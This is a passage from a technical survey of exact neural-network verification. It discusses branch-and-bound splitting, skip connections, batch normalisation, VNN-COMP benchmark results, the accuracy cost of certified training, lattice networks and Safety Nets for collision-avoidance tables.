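  - x1 ≥ 0: bound 2.67, still open.
    - x2 ≤ 0 as well: bound 2.5, closed.
    - x2 ≥ 0 as well: bound 2.5, closed.

This takes five nodes, as many as splitting the ReLUs did. The two methods differ for tighter thresholds. At the corner x1 = x2 = 1, the second neuron's pre-activation is exactly 0, so the neuron is unstable in every box around that corner. For a square box with sides of length h, the bound is 2 + h/2, so proving y ≤ 2.1 requires sides of at most 0.2. Splitting the inputs can never prove y ≤ 2, but splitting the ReLUs still proves y ≤ 2 in five nodes.

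The number of inputs also limits the method, because cutting the range of each of d inputs once produces 2^d boxes. That is 32 boxes for five inputs and about 10^236 for the 784 pixels of an MNIST image.

The aircraft-collision networks suit input splitting well because they take only five sensor measurements. Bunel and colleagues tested solvers on 188 properties of these networks, with a limit of two hours for each property. Reluplex, the solver of Katz and colleagues, settled 79.26%. BaBSB, a method that splits inputs, settled 98.40% within one hour and reached Reluplex's share about a hundred times faster.

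For each of the five inputs, BaBSB estimates the bounds on both halves with a fast approximate formula. It cuts the input whose worse half has the best bound. It then recomputes the bounds of every neuron with linear programs, which makes each node slow to process. The table gives average times on 20 of the properties.

| Method | What it splits | Time per node (s) |
|---|---|---|
| BaBSB | The input with the best estimate | 1.81 |
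| BaB | The input with the widest range | 2.11 |
| reluBaB | The first unstable ReLU | 1.69 |
| Reluplex | ReLUs that it has often had to repair | 0.30 |
| MILP solver with linear-programming bounds | Binary variables | 0.017 |
| Planet | ReLUs, in no particular order | 0.0015 |

BaBSB took over a thousand times as long per node as Planet, but it needed far fewer nodes because its bounds were tighter. Estimating which input was best to cut, instead of cutting the widest one, reduced the number of nodes about tenfold.

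Splitting inputs contributed little by itself. BaB, which splits inputs, performed about as well as reluBaB, which splits ReLUs, and both recompute all the bounds at every node. Most of the gain came from recomputing the bounds and carefully choosing which input to split, which takes little computation when there are only five inputs. Some of BaBSB's lead over Reluplex and Planet may also come from software, since both use a linear-programming solver that is probably slower than BaBSB's.

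Input splitting can do poorly even on networks with few inputs. Bunel and colleagues also built 81 artificial networks called TwinStream, with 5 to 25 inputs. Each contains two identical copies of a random network, subtracts one copy's output from the other's and adds a small positive constant. The true output is therefore always that constant, but a relaxation treats the copies as partly independent and allows negative values. The methods that split inputs did worst on these networks, and the MILP solver did best. A plausible reason is that the margin is equally small everywhere, so the search can't discard any large part of the input region early.

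On the smaller of the two MNIST networks, BaBSB solved far fewer of the simple properties within 100 seconds than the MILP solver did. The time BaBSB takes to choose a split grows at least in proportion to the number of inputs, and an MNIST image has 784. Another method, reluBaB, solved none of the properties within 100 seconds. It solves up to two linear programs per neuron at every node, so at 0.17 seconds per program, a single node could take about seven minutes with 1,226 neurons.

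BaBSR, the method that Bunel and colleagues designed for such networks, splits ReLUs and uses looser bounds inside the network because they take less computation. It ranks all the unstable ReLUs in a single backward pass and solves one linear program per subproblem. On the larger MNIST network, it clearly outperformed the MILP solver. On the smaller one, it was faster on easy properties, but the MILP solver did slightly better on the hardest. Bunel and colleagues suspect that the ranking becomes unreliable after many splits. On the larger network, the linear programs are so slow that the search may end before this happens.

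## Residual connections and batch normalisation

In the networks covered so far, each layer feeds only the next one. A residual network also has skip connections, each of which adds the input x of a small group of layers to the group's output F(x). The group, called a residual block, then computes x + F(x). Residual networks train faster than plain ones, and most large image classifiers use them.

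An exact encoding needs only the linear equation y = x + F(x) for the addition, so a skip connection adds no binary variables. It also barely enlarges the linear programs, because a neuron with a 3 × 3 filter over 16 channels already has 144 weights and the skip connection adds only one more coefficient.

### Batch normalisation after training

Batch normalisation rescales each channel of a layer:

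y = γ·(z − μ)/σ + β.

During training, μ and σ are the channel's mean and standard deviation over the current batch of images, so the output for one image depends on the others in the batch. The network learns γ and β during training. After training, μ and σ are fixed, so the formula becomes an affine function of z.

After training, batch normalisation multiplies each value by a constant and adds another, so a verifier can merge it into the preceding convolution. For example, if the convolution computes z = 0.3·x1 − 0.4·x2 + 1 and batch normalisation has mean μ = 2, standard deviation σ = 0.5, scale γ = 1 and shift β = 0, then y = 2z − 4 = 0.6·x1 − 0.8·x2 − 2, which is still a weighted sum plus a constant. Interval arithmetic gives the same bounds whether or not the verifier merges the layers, because each y depends on a single z.

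The learned shift β can still affect the number of binary variables. Suppose a neuron's normalised input follows a bell curve over all images, with mean β and standard deviation 1, and its bounds around each image extend 0.5 in both directions. The neuron is unstable for 38% of the images when β = 0 and for 6% when β = −2.

### Two paths from the same input

Skip connections can make verification harder by loosening the bounds. Take the block

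y = x + ReLU(−x), with x between −1 and 1.

If x is positive, the ReLU returns 0 and y = x. If x is negative, the ReLU returns −x and y = 0. The true range of y is therefore [0, 1].

Interval arithmetic bounds the two terms separately, giving [−1, 1] for x and [0, 1] for the ReLU, so it bounds their sum by [−1, 2]. The sum cannot reach either end, because the ReLU returns 1 when x = −1 and 0 when x = 1.

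The LP relaxation uses the same variable x in both terms. The triangle gives ReLU(−x) ≤ (1 − x)/2, so y ≤ (x + 1)/2, which is at most 1. The two lower edges give y ≥ x and y ≥ 0, so the relaxation finds the exact range, [0, 1]. It always does so with one input and one ReLU, because the triangle is the convex hull. Larger blocks can have loose bounds.

A method preserves the link between the two paths only if it traces both back to the point where they split, as the linear programs and some faster methods do. For example, a zonotope writes each value as a weighted sum of shared terms between −1 and 1, which represent the inputs and the relaxation errors. Other verifiers, such as GenBaB, pass linear bounds back from the output. *Scaling provable adversarial defenses* (Wong, Metzen and colleagues, 2018) keeps the skip connections in the backward pass and reverses their direction, so the coefficients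 from the two paths add up where they meet. For the upper bound in the example, x has coefficients of 1 from the skip connection and −½ from the ReLU, which add up to ½.

| Method | Bounds on y | What it computes |
|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | [−1, 2] | Two numbers per neuron |
| Zonotope with the usual ReLU relaxation | [−0.5, 1] | One coefficient per neuron and shared term |
| Lines passed back, with fixed parallel slopes | [−0.5, 1] | One backward pass per bound |
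| Lines passed back, with adjusted slopes | [0, 1] | Repeated backward passes |
| Linear programs | [0, 1] | Up to two linear programs per neuron |

The lower bound of −0.5 comes from the inequality ReLU(−x) ≥ −x/2, which gives y ≥ x/2. Changing the slope from −1/2 to −1 gives ReLU(−x) ≥ −x and therefore y ≥ 0. α-CROWN adjusts such slopes automatically.

On a large network, keeping the link takes much more memory and time than interval arithmetic. For 107,496 ReLUs and the 3,072 input values of a CIFAR-10 image, interval arithmetic stores about 215,000 numbers. Storing one coefficient for every pair of ReLU and input value takes 330 million numbers, or about 1.3 gigabytes in 32-bit arithmetic. Processing the neurons in batches reduces the memory needed but not the amount of computation.

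The computation this requires grows quadratically with the number of hidden units. For training, Wong and colleagues replaced it with an estimate from a fixed number of random vectors, which requires computation that grows only linearly. They compute the full bound at test time because an estimate cannot support a proof. Training on CIFAR-10 with 50 random vectors took 466 seconds per pass through the data for a plain network with 62,464 hidden units and 1,685 seconds for a residual network with 107,496.

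### Loose bounds over many blocks

Suppose a network stacks ten copies of the block above. The first block's output is never negative, so the other nine return their input unchanged and the true output range stays [0, 1]. Interval arithmetic raises the upper bound by 1 at every block, up to 11, and leaves the lower bound at −1, so all ten ReLUs appear unstable and are each given a binary variable. Bounding with linear programs shows that the first output lies in [0, 1], so the other nine ReLUs are stably inactive and the encoding needs only one binary variable.

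An identity skip connection also prevents interval bounds from shrinking. The interval width after a block is the width of x plus the width of F(x). If F halves the width, eight plain layers reduce it to 1/256 of its starting value, while eight residual blocks multiply it by about 26.

*On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* (2024) reports a similar effect in untrained networks. At ε = 24/255, the training loss computed from interval bounds was orders of magnitude larger for PreActResNet18, an 18-layer residual network, than for plain convolutional networks. The networks also differ in size and depth, so skip connections may explain only part of the gap.

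Every training method in that comparison gave higher accuracy under attack on a plain seven-layer network than on PreActResNet18. These methods included adversarial training, which uses no bounds, so loose bounds can't be the only reason for the difference.

### The residual network of Tjeng and colleagues

Tjeng and colleagues verified a CIFAR-10 network with 107,496 ReLUs that came from Wong and colleagues. It has nine convolutional layers in four blocks, followed by two fully connected layers. At ε = 8/255, few of the 10,000 test images needed an exact solver.

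| Result | Images |
|---|---|
| Misclassified without any change | 7,293 |
| Adversarial example found by a gradient-based attack | 359 |
| Adversarial example found only by the exact solver | 77 |
| Proved robust | 2,240 |
| Not settled in time | 31 |

An attack and an earlier approximate method had already settled all but 200 images. The exact solver found 77 more adversarial examples, raised the number of proofs from 2,148 to 2,240 and left 31 images unresolved. Those 31 are 1.1% of the 2,707 images that the network classified correctly, which is a fairer measure than their 0.31% share of the whole test set.

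The network was easy to verify because Wong and colleagues had trained it to minimise a provable bound on its worst-case error. They report that this training often forces many filters and weights to become exactly zero. On average, Tjeng and colleagues proved 98% of the ReLUs stable around each image, leaving 1,906 that needed binary variables. At least half of the images needed no branching, and the solver explored a mean of 41 nodes per image.

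The same verifier took 22 seconds per image on a plain CIFAR-10 network with 6,244 ReLUs, compared with 15 on the residual one. The plain network was tested with smaller input changes (ε = 2/255) and had only 371 unstable ReLUs, but it classified 61% of unmodified images correctly, compared with 27% for the residual network. The residual network's result shows that an exact solver can handle skip connections in a network of this size, but not that it could do so in an accurate one.

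### Residual networks in the verification competitions

The annual International Verification of Neural Networks Competition gives better evidence on deeper residual networks. *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024) describes two residual networks for CIFAR-100 (100 classes) and one for Tiny ImageNet (200 classes). Each has eight residual blocks and 17 or 19 convolutional layers. The larger CIFAR-100 network is almost a standard ResNet-18. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) describes the same Tiny ImageNet benchmark, and the 2026 competition used all three networks.

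Each benchmark has 200 images, with a limit of 100 seconds per image. The benchmarks exclude images that CROWN, a fast method that propagates linear bounds backward through the network without branching, could already prove robust. The remaining images are therefore harder than a random sample.

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report these results for the winning tool, α,β-CROWN:

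| Benchmark | Networks | Proved | Counterexample found | Not settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | Two residual | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Tiny ImageNet | One residual | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet | Six plain, seven layers | 27 | 11 | 22 |

α,β-CROWN settled 80% and 88.5% of the residual properties but only 63% of the plain ones. This does not mean that residual networks are easier to verify, because the two groups of properties were chosen differently. The plain benchmark has 60 properties, and 18 of them were included because α,β-CROWN had failed to settle them in 1,000 seconds.

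Most of the proofs on the residual networks probably needed branching. SuperSimple, a baseline tool that uses CROWN and α-CROWN without branching, found almost as many counterexamples as the winner but proved nothing. It ran without a GPU, though, so it may also have run out of time.

These results extend exact methods well beyond the nine convolutional layers of Tjeng and colleagues' network. However, the benchmark descriptions omit the residual networks' natural accuracy, and estimating certified accuracy would require an unfiltered sample.

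Skip connections can also help to state a property. Another of the competition's benchmarks requires proving that a controller's output stays close to a linear function of its input. A skip connection carries the input to a linear output layer, which computes the difference. Several tools settled all 60 properties, but the network has only four inputs.

### Plain and residual networks under the same training

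Wong and colleagues trained plain and residual networks with the same method on CIFAR-10, but the networks differ in size. Each cell below gives natural accuracy, then certified accuracy. The certified figures come from an approximate bound, so the true values may be higher.

| Network | Hidden units | ε = 2/255 (%) | ε = 8/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small plain | 6,244 | 61.1 / 47.3 | 27.8 / 20.8 |
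| Large plain | 62,464 | 68.7 / 53.4 | 19.4 / 16.6 |
| Residual | 107,496 | 68.3 / 53.9 | 28.7 / 21.8 |

The residual network had 72% more hidden units than the large plain network, and its certified accuracy was half a percentage point higher at ε = 2/255. At ε = 8/255, it was 5 points higher, but the small plain network came within about a point of the residual network. The large plain network probably trained badly at that ε, so skip connections may have helped with training. The comparison can't separate any such benefit from the effect of size.

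However, *Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet* (2023) reports that several papers found lower certified accuracy for residual networks than for plain convolutional ones on CIFAR-10. It suggests that the cause may be how these methods train residual networks, since larger capacity should help.

*Identity Connections in Residual Nets Improve Noise Stability* (2019) also traces the difference to training. It proves that simplified residual networks are equivalent to plain networks with the same parametric complexity but a different starting point for training. In the simplest case, a skip connection goes around one weight matrix W, and x + Wx = (I + W)x, where I is the identity matrix, so a verifier can merge the two paths into one ordinary layer. The result doesn't cover batch normalisation or skip connections that span several layers, so it doesn't apply to the networks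 in the competitions.

The closest comparison of networks with and without skip connections at equal depth concerns a different threat, an attacker who changes the labels of training examples. *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (2024) tested graph networks, which classify the nodes of a graph, with one, two and four layers. At every depth, certified robustness with skip connections was at least as high as without them. This result may not carry over to changes in an image's pixels.

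A direct test on images would be to train the same network with and without skip connections, then compare unstable ReLUs, solving time, and natural and certified accuracy. Recent work on training for certified accuracy has focused on plain networks. For example, *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) compares convolutional networks of five, seven and nine layers and finds that a wide seven-layer network gives very strong trade-offs between natural and certified accuracy.

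### Layers that multiply two activations

Adding two activations is linear, but multiplying them is not. Attention, the central operation of transformers, multiplies weights computed from the input by other values computed from the same input. In an ordinary layer, the weights are constants at verification time, so multiplying by them is linear.

Let p = v·w, where v and w both depend on the input. Along the line v = w = t, the product is t², which is a curve, so a MILP cannot encode it exactly. The tightest linear relaxation when v and w range over [−1, 1] is:

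- p ≥ v + w − 1
- p ≥ −v − w − 1
- p ≤ v − w + 1
- p ≤ w − v + 1

At v = w = 0 the true product is 0, but these constraints allow any value from −1 to 1. In general, the largest error is a quarter of the product of the two interval widths. Splitting the range of v in half halves the largest error, but no finite number of splits removes it. Interval arithmetic also treats the factors as independent, as it does with skip connections. If v and w are equal, their product lies between 0 and 1, but interval arithmetic gives [−1, 1].

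A product has an exact MILP encoding when one factor can only be 0 or 1. A ReLU is such a product, z multiplied by its on-off state, and the four inequalities of the standard encoding describe it exactly. One part of a network could therefore control another through an on-off switch, and MILP solvers could still handle the network. A smooth gate, such as a sigmoid multiplied by another activation, rules out an exact MILP.

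Transformers have two further non-linear parts. Softmax turns attention scores into weights using exponentials and a division. Layer normalisation divides by the standard deviation of the current input's activations, so unlike batch normalisation it does not become affine after training.

Ladner and colleagues describe a competition benchmark with two small CIFAR-10 vision transformers that use batch normalisation in place of layer normalisation. The transformers have two and three layers, three attention heads each and at most 76,000 parameters, while the CIFAR-100 residual networks have 2.5 to 3.8 million. The transformers' natural accuracy is 59.8% and 62.2%, and the properties to be verified allow each pixel to change by at most 1/255.

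## What networks built for exact verification give up in accuracy

An ordinary residual network labels about 95% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly. In the 2026 verification competition, the CIFAR-10 networks trained for provable robustness reach up to 85% when they must withstand changes of up to 2/255 per pixel, and up to 58% at 8/255. The loss may come partly from the networks' small size, partly from restrictions on their architecture and partly from the robust training itself. A faster verifier would let designers use larger and less restricted networks, but might not recover the accuracy lost to robust training.

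### The networks in the 2026 competition

Ladner and colleagues list the operations and network sizes in 25 of the competition's 30 benchmarks. ReLU is the only non-linear operation in 14 of them, and four use max pooling. In seven of the 25, at most six inputs vary. The table gives some examples.

| Task | Non-linear operations | Inputs | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety certificates for control systems | ReLU | 2–6 | 1,000–4,000 |
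| Aircraft-collision advisories | ReLU | 5 | 13,000 |
| Sentence classification | ReLU | 30 | 4,000 |
| Malware classification | ReLU | 4,000 | 102,000–1.5 million |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | ReLU | 3,072 | 2.5–3.8 million |
| Traffic signs | Sign, max pooling | 2,700–12,000 | 0.9–1.7 million |
| Power-grid planning | ReLU, sigmoid, sine and cosine | 22–402 | 4,000–680,000 |
| ImageNet photographs (VGG-16) | ReLU, max pooling | about 150,000 | 138 million |

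Benchmarks with the largest networks usually restrict the verification problem in some other way. One contains image generators with up to 68 million parameters but only five inputs. Some of the 18 properties for VGG-16 allow only one pixel to change. Another benchmark covers camera movements as small as a hundredth of a millimetre.

Some teams changed their networks to suit the verifiers. The object-detection benchmark replaces YOLOv2's backbone, the part that extracts features from the image, with a much smaller network. A database index that normally uses a tree of small networks was rebuilt as one larger network because verifiers handle the switch between networks badly. For a drone controller, the team replaced the equations of motion, which contain trigonometric functions, with a small ReLU network that approximates them. A proof about the drone then covers the approximation and may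 not hold for the original equations. Ladner and colleagues do not report how much accuracy any of these changes cost.

### CIFAR-10 accuracy in 2026

The competition also provides recent accuracy figures. Konstantin Kaulen, one of the organisers, trained six plain convolutional networks with MTL-IBP, which minimises a weighted average of two losses. One is computed from adversarial examples and can underestimate the worst-case loss, while the other is computed with interval arithmetic and overestimates it. Kaulen describes the networks as state of the art. He then ran α,β-CROWN on all 10,000 test images for each network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image.

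| Task | Network | Natural accuracy (%) | Certified accuracy (%) | Timed out (%) | Certified accuracy if all timeouts are robust (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ε = 2/255 | Seven layers | 83.54 | 66.04 | 6.58 | 72.62 |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 2/255 | Seven layers, wide | 85.37 | 60.28 | 14.33 | 74.61 |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | Seven layers | 57.19 | 35.49 | 1.34 | 36.83 |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | Seven layers, wide | 57.74 | 34.60 | 1.32 | 35.92 |
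| Tiny ImageNet, ε = 1/255 | Seven layers | 41.21 | 27.81 | 2.36 | 30.17 |
| Tiny ImageNet, ε = 1/255 | Seven layers, wide | 41.89 | 28.35 | 4.01 | 32.36 |

These pairs vary width under one training method. At 2/255, the wide network had 1.8 points more natural accuracy than the narrower one and 5.8 points less certified accuracy. But it also had more than twice as many timeouts, so its true robust accuracy could be from 60.3% to 74.6%, compared with 66.0% to 72.6% for the narrower one. The wide network may therefore be more robust but harder to verify. The ranges at 8/255 also overlap slightly. Ladner and colleagues do not say whether both widths used the same training settings, so width may not explain the whole difference.

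Certified training has improved a lot since 2018. At 2/255, the narrower seven-layer network has 15 points more natural accuracy and 12 points more certified accuracy than Wong and colleagues' 2018 residual network. At 8/255, the gains are 28 and 14 points. The seven-layer network has no skip connections, so the gains probably come more from better training and tighter verification than from the architecture.

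Verification takes a lot of computing time. The 2,994 timeouts across the six networks took about 830 hours, or 35 days on one machine. In a similar test of depth, from the study of interval-bound training mentioned earlier, a wide seven-layer network did very well.

### The cost of robust training

Comparing networks with the same architecture can separate the effect of training from that of design. Tjeng and colleagues verified two copies of the same small convolutional network on MNIST at ε = 0.1, one trained with a provable bound and the other with adversarial examples.

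| Training | Natural error | Adversarial error | Mean time per image (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provable bound | 1.89% | 4.38% | 3.52 |
| Adversarial examples | 0.96% | between 4.21% and 7.21% | 135.74 |

Natural error is 100% minus the natural accuracy, and adversarial error also counts images that the network misclassifies after some allowed change. Training on the provable bound roughly doubled the natural error and made verification almost 40 times as fast. The adversarially trained network may be the more robust of the two, but this is unknown because the solver ran out of time on 3% of the images. That network also had an ℓ1 penalty on its weights, which usually helps verification, so the comparison probably understates how much the bound-based training helped verification.

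The size of the allowed change, ε, matters more than the choice between these two methods. Tjeng and colleagues also verified versions of the same network trained on the provable bound for larger values of ε.

| ε | Natural error | Adversarial error | Mean time per image (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.89% | 4.38% | 3.52 |
| 0.2 | 4.23% | 10.68% | 7.32 |
| 0.3 | 11.40% | 25.79% | 5.13 |
| 0.4 | 26.13% | 48.98% | 5.07 |

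Every adversarial error in this table is exact, because the solver finished on every image. All four networks have the same architecture, but the natural error rises almost fourteenfold while the time per image ranges from 3.5 to 7.3 seconds. The network for ε = 0.1 came from an earlier paper than the training code for the other three, which may explain a small part of the difference.

Some of this loss is unavoidable with any architecture or training method. At ε = 0.5, an attacker could turn every image into the same uniform grey. A classifier gives that grey image one label, so it can be robust only on images from that one class.

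The seven-layer CIFAR-10 networks show a similar drop in accuracy as ε grows. Raising ε from 2/255 to 8/255 lowers natural accuracy by 26 points for the narrower network and 28 for the wider one. The two widths differ by at most 2 points.

### Keeping the accuracy and losing the proof

When a network isn't trained for provable bounds, many images that seem robust have no proof of robustness. *Solution-aware vs global ReLU selection* (Liao, Genest and colleagues, 2025) measured this on several networks. The table gives the natural accuracy, the share of images that withstood attacks and the share that α,β-CROWN proved robust within 2,000 seconds per image.

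| Network | ReLUs | Natural accuracy | Withstood attacks | Proved robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, five layers of 100, ε = 0.026 | 500 | 99% | 90% | 40% |
| MNIST, six layers of 500, ε = 0.035 | 3,000 | 100% | 94% | 44% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarially trained, ε = 2/255 | 16,634 | 78% | 62% | 42% |
| CIFAR-10, residual network of Wong and colleagues, ε = 8/255 | 107,496 | 29% | 25% | 25% |

The last network is the only one in the table trained for easy verification. The solver needed about two seconds per image on it and left none undecided. On the smallest MNIST network, which has about 1/200 as many ReLUs, the solver left half the images undecided.

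On that MNIST network, raising the time limit from 10 to 2,000 seconds increased the share of proofs only from 33% to 40%. Encoding the whole network as a MILP also gave 40%, with a limit of 10,000 seconds.

Liao and colleagues then tried many small MILPs instead of one large search. Their method first runs α,β-CROWN briefly to settle the easy images. For the rest, it bounds one neuron at a time with a MILP that gives binary variables only to the few ReLUs that matter most for that neuron and uses the triangle relaxation for the others. It chooses these ReLUs by solving one linear program and checking where the solution differs from the true ReLU outputs. Across the networks not trained for easy verification, this left 8% to 15% of images undecided, compared with 20% to 58% for α,β-CROWN alone, and took an average of 46 to 420 seconds per image.

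So at least part of the apparent difficulty of verifying accurate networks comes from the solver, not the network. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network is still a poor alternative to one trained with certified training. Its natural accuracy is about 5 points below that of the seven-layer network at the same ε, although the two also differ in architecture and training.

### The cost of small size

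Tjeng and colleagues' small and large convolutional networks, both trained on provable bounds, differ mainly in size. At ε = 0.1, the large network had a natural error of 1.19%, compared with 1.89% for the small one, and so recovered most of the accuracy that the small one had lost relative to adversarial training. These two networks came from different papers, however, so they also differed in training. At ε = 0.3, natural error fell only from 11.40% to 11.16%. Extra size helped less under the stricter robustness requirement, as with the CIFAR-10 networks above.

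Removing weights from a trained network is another way to make it smaller. Tjeng and colleagues did this to the MNIST network with one hidden layer of 500 neurons, the slowest in their earlier comparison. They set the smallest weights in each layer to zero and scaled up the others to keep the sum of absolute weights constant.

| Weights set to zero (hidden / output layer) | Natural error | Adversarial error, between | Mean time (s) | Timed out |
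|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% / 0% | 4.18% | 14.36% and 30.81% | 312.4 | 16.5% |
| 50% / 25% | 4.22% | 14.60% and 25.25% | 196.0 | 10.7% |
| 80% / 25% | 4.22% | 15.03% and 18.26% | 69.7 | 3.2% |
| 90% / 25% | 4.93% | 17.97% and 18.76% | 22.2 | 0.8% |

Removing 80% of the hidden layer's weights added only 0.04 points of natural error and made verification more than four times as fast. The solver also proved robustness for 12.6% more of the test images, because fewer runs timed out. When 90% of the weights were removed, the network became less accurate and the share of images proved robust fell slightly. The network was not retrained after the weights were removed, and retraining might have recovered some of the loss.

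Verification difficulty can also change without any change in accuracy. A competition benchmark called Relusplitter takes existing networks and rewrites them so that they compute the same function with more unstable neurons. For example, a ReLU whose input z lies between 1 and 3 is stable and always returns z. The expression

2 + ReLU(z − 2) − ReLU(2 − z)

also equals z, but both of its ReLUs are unstable. At z = 2, their triangle relaxations allow any value from 1.5 to 2.5. The rewritten network makes exactly the same predictions, so a network's accuracy does not determine how hard it is to verify. A designer would want to go the other way and find an easier network that computes the same function.

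### Two-level lattice networks

Some architectures make verification easier by design. A two-level lattice network, which James Ferlez and Yasser Shoukry have studied for this reason, computes

f(x) = max over j of ( min over i in S_j of g_i(x) ).

Here g_1 to g_N are affine functions of the input and S_1 to S_M are sets that select some of them. The network takes the smallest selected value within each set, then the largest of these minima. ReLUs can compute both steps, as in the maxout neurons described earlier.

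The two-neuron example from the first section fits this form, because

ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2) = max(0, x1 + x2, x1 − x2, 2·x1).

Each set contains a single function. With inputs between −1 and 1, the largest values of the four functions are 0, 2, 2 and 2, so the maximum of f is 2. Finding this maximum takes no branching, whereas the MILP search needed five nodes to prove the weaker bound y ≤ 2.5.

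In general, proving that f never exceeds a threshold t takes one linear program per set. The program for set S_j maximises r subject to r ≤ g_i(x) for every i in S_j, with x in the allowed region. If no program's optimum exceeds t, then f never exceeds t in that region. Solving all the programs takes polynomial time for any number of inputs.

Proving that f never falls below t is harder. f is below t exactly when every set contains at least one function below t. The equations g_i(x) = t cut the input space into regions, just as N ReLUs in a single layer do. Inside a region, each function stays on one side of t, so testing one allowed input from each region that contains any is enough to show whether f ever falls below t. For a fixed number of inputs d, the number of regions grows at most in proportion to N^d, which is polynomial in N.

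This direction depends on the number of inputs being fixed. If it can grow, finding a counterexample is NP-hard, by a reduction from 3-SAT. Each variable in the formula becomes an input x_i between 0 and 1, with the function x_i representing the variable and 1 − x_i its negation. Each clause becomes a set containing the functions for its literals, and t = ½. A function below ½ represents a true literal, and x_i and 1 − x_i cannot both be below ½, so the output can fall below ½ if and only if the formula has a solution.

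The competition includes 32 lattice networks, with two inputs between −2 and 2 and up to N = M = 64. For the largest, checking an upper bound requires solving 64 small linear programs, and checking a lower bound requires examining at most 2,081 regions. The same network can need up to 4,095 binary variables if it is built from pairwise maxima and minima. General-purpose tools receive the networks as fully connected layers with many zero weights and have no direct access to the lattice.

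In principle, this structure doesn't reduce accuracy, since every continuous piecewise-linear function has a lattice form with enough affine functions and sets. In practice, the number needed may be very large. The competition networks can't show how much accuracy is lost, because Ferlez generated them at random and they perform no task. The guarantee also disappears for images. With 784 inputs, 64 functions can produce up to 2^64 regions, and only the check for an upper bound stays easy. For a two-class classifier that decides by the sign of f, robustness would therefore be easy to prove for images with negative outputs and possibly very hard to prove for the others.

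### Safety Nets

Another approach is to use a small network and store corrections for its mistakes separately. Aircraft collision-avoidance systems choose an advisory, such as "climb" or "turn left", from a table of possible encounters. Even a heavily reduced table needs about 4 GiB of memory, but a current flight computer has about 512 MB. In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) compressed the tables of two open-source prototypes, one for turns and one for climbs and descents.

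Their method trains small networks to reproduce the table and then runs them on every entry. A second, much smaller lookup table stores each input where a network gives the wrong advisory. In flight, the system checks this second table first and uses the network only if the input is not there. The combined system matches the original table on every entry, however inaccurate the networks are, but less accurate networks need more memory for the second table.

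Christensen and colleagues compared ReLU, LeakyReLU and GELU in networks with 2, 3, 5 or 7 hidden layers and 25 to 200 neurons per layer, and trained each network five times. ReLU left the smallest median share of inputs for the lookup table. Networks with the same number of layers and neurons need the same memory for their weights with any of the three activations, so the combined system was also smallest with ReLU. They suggest, but did not separately test, that ReLU did best because the advisories are constant over large regions with sharp boundaries, which suits a function that outputs exactly 0 for half of its inputs. GELU varied more between training runs.

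The final systems use ReLU and keep the best of the five runs for each network.

| System | Networks | Hidden layers | Correct without lookup | Networks (MiB) | Lookup table (MiB) | Combined (MiB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turns | 40 | 3 of 100 | 99.65% | 3.22 | 1.54 | 4.76 |
| Climbs and descents | 9 | 5 of 100 | 97.77% | 1.44 | 221.40 | 222.83 |

Small errors can add a lot of storage in the second system. Its original tables have about 36.5 million entries, so an error rate of 2.23% leaves about 810,000 inputs to store. Each percentage point of accuracy saves roughly 100 MiB. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a more compact file format would shrink the combined system to about 20 MiB, which would make accuracy matter much less.

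Larger networks would not have helped much, because the median error stopped improving beyond 50 to 100 neurons per layer, and networks with more than five hidden layers did worse. Keeping the networks small, which helps exact solvers, therefore sacrificed little accuracy on this task, where each network has three or four inputs. The real collision-avoidance tables have far more entries than these prototypes, so networks of the same sizes may be too small for them.

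This guarantee comes from running the network on a finite list of inputs. It needs no exact encoding, so it works equally well with GELU, but it covers only the listed inputs. For any other input, the system uses the closest entry in the list. Christensen and colleagues describe an earlier Safety Net, from 2021, that covered whole boxes of inputs instead. It ran a fast approximate verifier on 304,000 boxes and passed the undecided ones to the exact solvers Reluplex and Planet. Its networks used only ReLU and took up at least 122 MB, compared with at most 162 kB for the lookup table.

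### Measuring the cost of architecture alone

The Safety Net study comes closest to isolating an architectural choice, since it varied the activation while keeping the layers and the training procedure the same. Using ReLU did not reduce accuracy, but the networks only had to memorise a table, while an image classifier has to handle images it has never seen. Tjeng and colleagues' two networks differ only in training, and the seven-layer networks differ only in width and ε. Among the competition's binarized traffic-sign networks, the best reaches 96.5% accuracy and the purely binary one 81.5%, but they also differ in image size and layers, so the gap may have several causes.

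A study that isolates architecture needs at least four groups of networks, combining two architectures with two kinds of training. Suppose the results for natural accuracy were these:

| | Ordinary training | Robust training |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted architecture | 95% | 60% |
| Restricted architecture | 92% | 59% |

In these invented figures, the restricted architecture lowers accuracy by 3 points with ordinary training but only 1 point with robust training. Robust training lowers accuracy by 35 points for the unrestricted architecture and 33 points for the restricted one. Without the ordinary-training column, a designer could not tell whether the restrictions matter less under robust training or never mattered much.

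The restrictions also need separate tests, because a network with ReLU, strided convolution and no skip connections differs from the unrestricted one in three ways. The study would change one at a time and include a version with all three. It would also need the following controls.

- **Size.** Each variant should appear once with the same number of filters and once with the same number of parameters.
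- **Tuning.** Training settings that suit one architecture may not suit another. Each variant should get the same number of tuning runs instead of the same settings.
- **Trade-offs.** MTL-IBP can favour natural or certified accuracy, depending on the weight of the two losses. Comparing certified accuracy at equal natural accuracy prevents one variant from appearing better only because its weighting differs.
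- **Repeats.** With 10,000 test images, the standard error of an accuracy near 60% is about half a point, and retraining adds more variation. The difference of 0.55 points between the two widths at 8/255 could be noise.
- **Timeouts.** Each certified accuracy should come with its upper limit, as in the CIFAR-10 table, and with the accuracy under a strong attack.

The last control matters most for the unrestricted networks. An exact solver may never finish on a GELU network, so its certified accuracy would mostly reflect the solver's limits. Natural accuracy and accuracy under attack can be measured for every architecture, and comparing them with certified accuracy shows how much of the loss comes from verification.

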